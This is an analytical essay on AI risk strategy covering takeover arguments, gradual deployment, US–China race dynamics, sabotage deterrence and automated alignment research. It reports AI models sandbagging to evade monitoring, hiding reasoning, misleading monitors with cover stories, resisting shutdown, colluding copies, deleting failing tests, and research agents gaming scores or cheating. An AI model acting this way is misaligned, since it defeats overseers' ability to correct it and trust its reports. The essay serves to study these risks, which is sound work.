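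Shlegeris agrees that one difference, the power to win, is frightening. An AI that was only pretending to be aligned would behave well as long as misbehaving would get it caught, so good test results would be weak evidence of what it would do later. Current models already have some of the skills needed for this. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, which makes it harder to monitor. In tests of whether it could evade monitoring, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately underperforming. These tests don't show that it would do so unprompted, but developers can no longer assume that a model would lack the skill to try.

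Another assumption is that the AI would resist correction. A car maker can simply recall a faulty model, but an AI might try to prevent its own shutdown because self-preservation, as Bostrom argued, is useful for almost any goal. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that by the time people discovered the AI's deception, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down. Sceptics point out that anybody can stop today's models by pressing a button. That works while a model runs only on computers its owners control, which is a good reason to keep models on those computers.

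The argument also assumes that other AI systems won't provide an adequate defence. Some critics expect thousands of systems from competing companies to keep one another in check, as firms do in a market. One reply is that these systems may be copies of only a few models. Unlike human conspirators, two copies with the same goal have nothing to gain by betraying each other. The OpenAI agents that passed notes to one another for months show that cooperation between copies can go unnoticed. But that case is not evidence that a different company's AI would have joined in, so unrelated models are still worth trying as guards, provided they are nearly as capable as the systems they guard.

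People could also lose control without any single takeover attempt. Amadori and colleagues describe possible routes ranging from a sudden takeover to a gradual handover in which AI replaces people throughout the economy, politics and society. A ministry might hand its tax assessments to AI one year and its budget forecasts the next, and each decision might be reversible at the time. After twenty years, it might have nobody left who could do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares's four steps don't describe this case, but it could be just as hard to repair.

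### The case for gradual deployment

AI companies have mostly followed a more hopeful theory, often called iterative deployment. They release a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last. They expect early failures to do limited harm, which gives developers time to fix them and governments and customers time to adapt. If the steps are small enough, the first system that could take over will closely resemble one that people already understand.

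Shlegeris's version of this argument is the most persuasive because it deals with deception directly. He sees no particular reason to expect AI to become able to scheme only when it becomes able to take over. If scheming starts earlier, developers can catch some schemers and study them while they are still weak. Suppose it starts four generations before a takeover is possible, and a new generation arrives every six months. Developers then have two years to find a remedy and test it on systems that actually deceive. If takeoff shortens the time between generations to six weeks, they have less than six months.

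One safety researcher who debated this with MIRI guessed that having three years with AI of roughly human ability before anything far stronger arrived would make an AI takeover a third as likely. The guess indicates how much the pace of AI progress matters to people on this side of the debate.

Yudkowsky replies that what developers will actually learn during those years matters more than what they could learn. He points out that their methods are already failing. For example, one of Anthropic's Claude models deleted tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code, and AI development continued without a pause to find better methods. On this view, gradual progress would help a civilisation more careful than ours. This part of the disagreement is about how companies and governments behave, and events in the second half of 2026 provide some evidence about that.

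### GPT-6.1 Astra and the Axios report

Failures have appeared before superhuman AI, and companies have responded. In tests of hacking skill, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that these included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, and both companies suspended some evaluations, according to Fortune (2026).

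The clearest example in favor of gradual deployment is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back in September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it was better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing hard tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

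OpenAI found the fault before its customers did and shelved the model, which is how the theory is supposed to work. But the episode is also evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that OpenAI had released the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier in September, with stronger controls against unauthorised actions. Good behavior didn't fully carry over even to the next version, like Shlegeris's machine breaking down on the way to Australia. Luckily, OpenAI tested the new model before releasing it. OpenAI didn't announce a fix, but said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expects to be even more capable.

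Cancelling a release also comes late, because the company has already trained and run the model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic staff used heavily for coding and generating data, although the company had no plans to release it. The gradual steps that customers see may therefore be smaller and later than those inside the laboratory.

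In late November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), in which more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. In internal tests, the models have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control, and the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or misled the people monitoring them with a cover story. Some insiders think researchers can fix this. Others want the companies to stop training new models, and there is a debate about keeping future ones for internal use only.

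The sources are anonymous, and employees who talk to reporters about a danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, the companies don't dispute the main point in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead.

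People seem to have had warning, since problems have appeared while, on Mills's account, no internal model yet surpasses humans in virtually every field. That counts against any version of the single-attempt argument in which the first sign of trouble is the catastrophe. But one of these problems is that reading a model's reasoning works less well on stronger models than it did on weaker ones, which seems to be a small-scale example of the argument's third step. If companies respond by keeping their best models to themselves, outsiders will see fewer of the failures from which institutions are supposed to learn.

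### Whether warnings lead to action

In a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky predicted that no event would persuade people in general that the time to act had come. He drew on an experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when two actors in the room ignored it. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, though it gives them little new information about the fire. Yudkowsky expected AI to produce many signs of danger, but none that would let people act without fear of looking foolish.

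He was too pessimistic about governments. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) found that the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress". By December, after the summer's break-ins, the White House had told developers to hire outside auditors and Congress had three serious bills before it. A visible accident changed policy within months, though a model that merely deceived its testers might not have.

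Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about the lack of an agreed signal. In August, OpenAI paused some of its work on safety grounds, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The two companies had similar models and similar incidents but drew opposite conclusions. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) says that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Stronger evidence of danger does not remove either motive, and it may well increase the fear of competitors.

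Governments and companies could agree in advance which test result or incident would oblige all of them to stop development, much as office workers already know that a fire alarm means they should leave. Such an agreement would take too long to negotiate once an emergency had begun. OpenAI says it will advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

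### Permanent outcomes without an AI takeover

Solving alignment would not make every mistake reversible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not everything depends on alignment, and list other "grand challenges". They define these as developments that people could handle well or badly, with at least a thousandth of the value of the future at stake, on a scale from immediate, painless human extinction to a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. Besides AI takeover, the list includes new weapons, damage to society's ability to work out what is true, and challenges nobody has thought of yet.

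The definition doesn't require strict permanence, so a stable world dictatorship would count even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. This seems sensible, because rulers have often called their regimes eternal and been wrong. For each outcome below, it helps to ask what would remove the things that have normally brought change.

**Concentrated power.** Even dictators depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. If AI systems that obeyed only the ruler did these jobs, the ruler would no longer employ the people needed for a coup from below. An uprising would face drones that fire on crowds when ordered to. Other governments would be at risk too, since an insider at a company that supplied an automated army could hide instructions in its software. The regime would become nearly permanent once no outside rival could defeat it and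 the ruler had settled the succession, since failed successions have ended many otherwise durable regimes.

**Locked-in values.** Even when the same group stays in power, its values can change, because rulers change their minds and their children often think differently. Values become locked in when this change stops. Constitutions and scriptures have preserved values for centuries, but each generation reinterprets them. An AI system could keep the same goals indefinitely, and its owners could copy it exactly and use it to choose officials, teach children and identify dissenters. Better alignment would make lock-in easier, because a regime could give its machines values that never drift. Surveillance that finds dissenters could also find people making a biological weapon, so simply banning it might remove one permanent danger and increase another.

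**The treatment of digital minds.** Some future AI systems may have experiences that matter morally, and nobody has a reliable test for this. People could err by mistreating beings that can suffer, or by giving extensive rights to programs that feel nothing. Either error could become hard to reverse. If most of the economy ran on the unpaid labour of digital minds, nearly every owner and voter would lose by freeing them. If the law instead gave each digital mind a vote, a program could be copied a million times before an election, and humans could soon be too small a minority to repeal the law. The first laws on digital minds may therefore matter far more than first laws usually do.

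**Claims on space.** Capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output and turning a tenth of that into useful work would give humanity more than a billion times the energy it uses today. With robots that could build more robots, whoever started first might occupy the best positions before others arrived. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory in space, but it does not clearly settle who owns what a company extracts. Whoever already held the resources could end up keeping them, because latecomers would have to dislodge an owner with vastly more energy and industry. States have an unusually good chance to agree on fair shares now, while none of them knows who would get there first.

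## What a lead in superhuman AI would be worth

An actor could establish a dictatorship that no rival can defeat, or own most of the resources in space, only by getting far ahead of everyone else. Strategists call a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, even if they unite against it.

An ordinary economic or military edge falls well short of a decisive advantage. In 1946 the United States had the world's largest economy and its only atomic bombs, and it still couldn't make the Soviet Union accept the Baruch Plan. A country with an economic edge can outspend its rivals, and one with a military edge is more likely to win a war, but rivals can still refuse its demands and make them hard to enforce. Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an "overwhelming" one. A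 country with a decisive advantage would almost certainly get its way but might lose some of its cities, while one with an overwhelming advantage would get its way and lose almost nothing. A government that could win only by losing cities might well prefer to bargain.

### How AI might give a decisive advantage, and what could prevent it

Faster research would contribute to every other kind of advantage. Suppose one country is six months ahead when AI starts doing research at ten times today's pace. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made another five years of progress at the old pace. But a thief could close the gap in a day by copying the model, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) calls security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". The thief would still need chips to run the model. China has fewer chips than the United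 States, so even if it stole the model, it could not run as many copies.

Imitation is slower than theft but harder to prevent. According to an article in Lawfare, new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and AI is likely to spread even faster.

Cyber operations could give an advantage soonest, because they need no factories. A superhuman hacker might shut down a rival's power grid, read its government's messages or corrupt its AI training. It would have much more trouble with machines that have no network connection, which can include nuclear command systems. Defenders could also use their own AI to find security flaws first, if it were nearly as good.

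New weapons are the most frightening possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja mention better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but think the ability to keep developing new weapons faster than anyone else would matter more than any single weapon. However, manufacturing and testing the weapons takes much longer than designing them.

The hardest obstacle is nuclear deterrence. If a country had 600 warheads and a surprise attack disabled 95% of them, it could still retaliate with 30. Delaney considers a speculative attack in which tiny drones jam the missile launchers, and expects dozens of warheads to survive it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if superhuman AI devised them. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, and compare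 people speculating about this to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to rule out a disarming attack, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

The evidence on persuasion is more limited. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI out-persuaded expert humans. A country might use such AI to persuade foreign officials to make concessions or to turn foreign voters against their own governments. But governments can block foreign messages, and officials have an obvious reason to distrust advice that benefits a rival.

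Economic growth would take longest. If two countries' economies start out equal, and one grows by 30% a year and the other by 3%, the first will be 1.6 times as large after two years and about ten times as large after ten. The slower country would therefore have years to copy the faster one's methods. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, examines when such a lead fades and when it reinforces itself.

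A lead of a few months would therefore be decisive only if takeoff were fast, the leader kept its models from being stolen, and it found a way to overcome nuclear deterrence before anyone stopped it. An August report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also concludes that the first country to reach human-level AI would not automatically dominate the world. He reasons that the country would still have to turn AI into economic, military and political influence, according to the Chinese-language news story *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (蕃新聞, 2026).

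Michael Mazarr goes further in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND. He expects superhuman AI to emerge through many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so that no country gets the chance to seize control. That is plausible if takeoff is slow, but the estimates of how fast AI could improve itself don't settle whether it will be.

### Why the belief shortens the time for safety work

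A government that believes the winner of an AI race will take everything will hurry, even if the belief is false. In 2024 a commission of the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought human-level AI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its normal procedures.

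In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) fear that, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

A race makes the timing condition harder to meet in two ways. It brings superhuman AI closer, and Rendall and colleagues expect it to take money and researchers away from safety and make states more secretive, which would slow the remaining safety work. Suppose a safety strategy takes ten years to develop and superhuman AI is twelve years away. The strategy will be ready with two years to spare. But if a race makes superhuman AI arrive in nine years and secrecy adds a year to the safety work, the strategy will be two years late. That delay would do the same harm even if winning the race turned out to be worth little.

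### The race as a game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In its best-known model of an AI race, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams skimp on safety to win. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a purely self-interested state would pause instead of racing.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*, the cost of catastrophe. Racing carries a 15% risk of this, a figure based on surveys of experts, and pausing carries none. Pausing only delays the outcome, so one of the two states still wins eventually.

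The odds of winning depend on the capability gap, Δ, and on technological uncertainty, σ. If both states make the same choice, the state in front wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

These assumptions give two thresholds. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing if both sides make the same choice. If its rival is pausing, the state does at least as well by pausing too when

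*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*q* − 1.

If its rival is racing, it does at least as well by pausing when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)*q* − 1.

If two equally capable states believe the winner takes everything, *q* is 0.5 and *W* is 1. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds are about 0.76 and 2.16. The table gives one state's average payoff at three values of *C*.

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
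|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.35 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.20 | Do what the rival does |
| 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.05 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

When *C* is 0.5, both states race and get 0.35 each, though each would get 0.50 if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When *C* is 1.5, which they call Trust, each state would rather pause, but only if it trusts the other to do the same. When *C* is 2.5, which they call Safe Harmony, each state pauses out of self-interest. The technology is the same in all three rows, and a state moves from racing to pausing only because its leaders come to think that losing control would be worse.

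In the remaining world, Subversion, one state is ahead. Suppose its lead gives it a 73% chance of winning if both make the same choice (Δ = 0.2), and *C* is 1. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from an accident. The laggard does best to race, because that gamble is its best chance of catching up.

A smaller prize also encourages restraint. With equal states and *C* at 1.5, cutting *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the higher threshold from 2.16 to about 1.2. Each state then pauses even if it doesn't trust the other. Evidence that a lead is worth less than leaders think could therefore improve safety as much as evidence that AI is dangerous.

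The assumption that pausing removes all risk makes restraint look better than it is, since a pause might end with alignment still unsolved. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that real states make more than one move, that more than two states may be involved, and that a loser might go on to build its own dangerous AI. They expect more players to leave less room for restraint.

They think leaders' estimates of *C* are rising, and cite public warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But most of that evidence concerns experts, the public and small agencies rather than leaders, and Trump's remark suggests the opposite. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

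RAND's Philip Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a more pessimistic game. The United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other cooperates, so both choose sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes to the game, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is surprising, because players who will meet again can usually punish cheating. Punishment may deter less when a breakthrough could end the game.

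Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI. So in both models, rivals who fear only each other tend to fight, but they begin to cooperate when they fear the technology enough. Roussel and colleagues' model leaves out sabotage, so it can't show whether a pause would last if each side could secretly attack the other's laboratories.

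### The case for an American lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead of China, partly for safety. If the two countries were level, he reasoned, neither could risk slowing down. A "healthy lead" would give the United States room to slow down for extra alignment work during the intelligence explosion, and then to negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. He also feared that a dictatorship with superhuman AI could last indefinitely.

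The model by Roussel and colleagues supports part of this. In the example with *C* at 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The laggard then wins about 44% of the time, and each win carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, so the overall risk is roughly 7%. Two equal states that didn't trust each other would both race and run the full 15% risk. If they did trust each other, both would pause and the risk would be zero. A lead is therefore a fairly good substitute for trust, but states still have reason to build trust because it could eliminate the risk that remains.

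The value of a lead also depends on its length. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) reports that Stokes, citing Epoch AI, puts America's lead in advanced models at "months". If alignment needs ten years of research at today's pace, using the whole lead for it would hardly help. Aschenbrenner's plan works much better if AI does the research, because at ten times today's pace, a six-month lead would be enough for research that would now take five years.

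Rendall and colleagues attack the plan's political assumptions. America would have to reach superhuman AI without provoking China into a preventive war. It would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its terms, or disarm and overthrow it without unbearable losses. An American monopoly might also produce a dictator at home. And the plan works only if the government in charge wants to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which says it is pursuing "global AI dominance".

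That last criticism is the most damaging. When it came time to slow down, the winners of the race would have to give up part of what they had raced for, and they could always argue that China was closer than it looked. Officials have begun to take safety more seriously since the summer's break-ins, but they have not promised to use a lead to work on it.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superhuman AI. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that Americans have constructed almost all of the story. Their best evidence about American intentions is that Washington has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd during a race. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence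 with over $53 billion of investment. A company's roadmap isn't a national programme, but China could start one if it became convinced that America was trying to win, so an American sprint might create the competition that was supposed to justify it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that China or any other power would stand by while a rival built superhuman AI. If the rival kept control of its AI, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres, and the threat of it would deter any state from starting. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

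Deterrence is one part of their strategy. They also want states to keep dangerous AI capabilities and the chips behind them away from terrorists and other rogue actors (non-proliferation), and to use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces (competitiveness).

Critics at RAND object that the threat isn't credible. As Mazarr restates their case, neither America nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, that AI companies are easy to hack, and that a blockade of the chip supply could last for years. They are probably right that today's projects are vulnerable to at least some sabotage. It is much less clear whether an attacker could stop a project for good or only disrupt it for a few weeks.

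Detection is a harder problem, because an attacker would need to know how far a rival had got. Mazarr doubts that intelligence reports could ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the critical stage, when AI does all the research on its successors, would probably last months or years and leave time to respond. They also propose inspections and other ways for states to watch each other's projects. But states would need to accept these before a crisis, and the threat of sabotage gives them a new reason to hide their work.

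There is also no obvious line at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest fully automated AI research as one red line, but argue that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. This comparison supports their argument less than it seems to, because a country knows when its power grid has gone down, while the share of research done by AI rises gradually and out of public view.

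RAND's greatest fear is escalation. If each side watched the other for signs of a breakthrough, a misreading could start a war, and Mazarr's group warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that superhuman AI would create this danger anyway, and that an escalation ladder of small, well-understood steps is safer than improvised attacks. They add that sabotage would be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, because it would slow the project and force its owners to spend money on protection.

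Delaney divides the theory into three claims, assuming America is the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superhuman AI to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China's sabotage would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that America would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. The percentages are personal guesses, but they illustrate how a strategy can probably fail even if each step is plausible.

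The strategy's non-proliferation and deterrence aims also conflict, because AI companies must guard against theft while leaving rival states able to break in. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM might oppose the highest level of computer security, and might want data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. A company that left a gap for Chinese intelligence could hardly be sure that nobody else would use it.

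In September the idea of attacking data centres led to a public dispute. Stokes said that US agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures, including military strikes, to stop China from reaching human-level AI first. He admitted that these measures could lead to all-out war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's *Global Times*, replied that Beijing should treat any such strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against the American mainland, according to 蕃新聞. Neither man speaks for his government. Stokes's proposal aims to stop China from getting there first but places no matching limit on America. Delaney warns that a country is likely to provoke escalation if it sabotages its rival while racing ahead itself.

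### Riding out a rival's breakthrough

RAND's alternative to threatening to destroy a rival's lead is to make that lead less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is for the country to avoid disaster however the race goes and keep its options open afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

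Mazarr's version includes formal promises by America and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, better intelligence about what the other is doing, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. Its most important part is resilience, including dispersed data centres, protected infrastructure and practice at running essential services when systems fail. Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the logic of the Cold War backwards. Peace then depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made striking first pointless. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to start a war over it.

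In the race model, resilience reduces *W*. If it cut the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7, the two equal states in the example above would no longer need to trust each other to pause.

The plan depends on Mazarr's assumption that no rival could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Spare data centres and well-drilled officials might help a country hold off a somewhat stronger rival, but not one whose AI had put it years ahead in every kind of weapon. Dispersing and fortifying data centres could also look like preparation for a sprint to superhuman AI, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja advise against drastic hardening. The strategy doesn't restrict AI progress, so it would add time for alignment research only by easing the pressure to race. Being able to withstand an attack from China would not make a misaligned AI built in America any less dangerous to Americans.

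## Whether AI can do the remaining safety work

The strongest argument against starting early is that AI could do much of the safety work itself. If AI can do ten years of alignment research in one year, there is much less reason to start decades ahead. The leading companies already plan to defer much of alignment, that is, to leave it until more capable AI can help solve it.

### The companies' plan

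*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the plan before criticising it. Developers build agents that can do practical alignment research, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that these agents aren't scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help human researchers align the next, slightly more capable generation and assemble the evidence that it is safe. Each generation helps with its successor in the same way. People delegate more each time, and hand over the main responsibility once agents are better than them at all of the research. The plan is attractive because nobody has to get from today's methods to aligned superhuman AI in a single step.

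In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and says the system can "also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), says that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's behavior carries over to situations unlike those in its training. He thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. If he is right, deferring safety work to AI may be unavoidable, because human researchers might not produce the theory even if they start early.

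Anthropic wants to automate alignment research so that safety work can keep pace as AI begins to build itself. Once Claude is better at alignment research than the best human researchers, Anthropic might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

Google DeepMind's published plans are less explicit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions safety measures invented by automated researchers only as a future development that a fuller plan would cover. But in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) explain that DeepMind's safety team now works on aligning near-future Gemini models partly because those models may drive AI research. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) write that the team typically targets AI of roughly human intelligence that greatly accelerates progress through advantages such as speed. The team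 does not usually target superintelligence.

Outside the companies, opinion is divided. Fortune (2026) reports that some people hope self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear the self-improvement itself. The plan can work only under four conditions:

1. The AI researchers are trustworthy enough to use.
2. People who are less capable than these systems can check their work.
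3. Safety research speeds up at least as much as capability research.
4. Developers have time to use the results before they build something more powerful.

### Work that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a safety programme would take people 20 years, and a fifth of it is work that AI can't speed up. If AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the programme takes

4 + 16/*s* years.

| Speed of the rest of the work | Length of the programme |
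|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 12 years |
| 10 times | 5.6 years |
| 50 times | 4.3 years |
| Unlimited | 4 years |

The programme can never take less than four years, however good the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. With AI doing its part 50 times as fast, the programme could finish within a two-year takeoff only if the work that AI can't speed up were no more than about 8% of the total.

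Some of that work is political, in addition to the clinical trials and construction. Anthropic points out that more intelligence can't bring forward an election. Official timetables also cause delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts that American regulators held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because they had to give 15 days' public notice.

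Human attention is also scarce. Anthropic's staff now receive code from AI faster than they can easily review it. At OpenAI, agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the agents' output. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks.

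Speeding up all research equally wouldn't solve the problem either, because safety work that would have finished too late would still finish too late. Suppose that at today's pace alignment needs 20 years and superhuman AI is 10 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and superhuman AI arrives in one. If a fifth of the alignment work can't go any faster, alignment takes 5.6 years.

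Safety research may well speed up less than capability research. Capability researchers can repeatedly train a model, score it and adjust the training, but alignment researchers can't safely test whether a powerful model would do serious harm by giving it the chance. Pachocki adds that current training methods tend to improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones, and accepts that progress in alignment may not sufficiently outpace progress in intelligence.

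A company could make up for this by giving safety research more computing power, but someone would have to decide to do so. In August, OpenAI moved its Astra model to more secure research environments, and within a week the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Training and experiments on other models took up about 85% of the difference. In the preceding weeks, however, OpenAI had used most of the computing power for its Astra-class training experiments to test safety and security improvements, so managers can redirect computing power to safety work when they choose to.

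### What AI has achieved in alignment research

In 2025, AI mainly helped with parts of safety work. That October, for example, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that tests models for misbehavior in simulated conversations. By spring 2026, agents were running whole projects.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment on a small version of the problem of supervising AI smarter than oneself. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and the score is the share of the performance gap between them that the teaching closes. A score of 0 means the stronger model performs no better than its teacher, and 1 means it performs as well as it can.

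Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods from earlier work and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent another five days on the problem. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum, reaching 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, roughly seven times as long as two people working eight-hour days for a week, so the two efforts weren't equal. But an hour of an agent's work cost only $22, and the plan's main attraction is that it's possible to buy so many hours at that price.

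The agents' discoveries were less useful elsewhere. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which it had not been designed for. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on programming worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, but it also noticed that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with.

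The agents also gamed the score. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the stronger model to choose that answer. Another was supposed to have the model predict whether code was correct, but it ran the code instead. Anthropic detected these tricks and disqualified the results.

A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on agents that tried to correct ten known faults, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods, then tested and revised them. Depending on the fault, they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

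On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced human researchers closed 20%. The comparison is biased toward the agents because the people had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise their proposals, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in a single run. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

In the trial closest to the companies' plan, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, while the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%. This is good evidence that one generation of AI can do much of the routine alignment work on the next. It is weaker evidence about research that needs new ideas, because the agents mostly refined methods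 people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used the same published technique. Anthropic also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

Even in this study some agents cheated. After learning that Claude sometimes took test answers from a remote server or reported only its most favourable results, Anthropic had Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of the agents' work. The model found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). At that rate, a safety assessment that relied on 30 independent pieces of work would have about a 52% chance of including at least one attempt to cheat.

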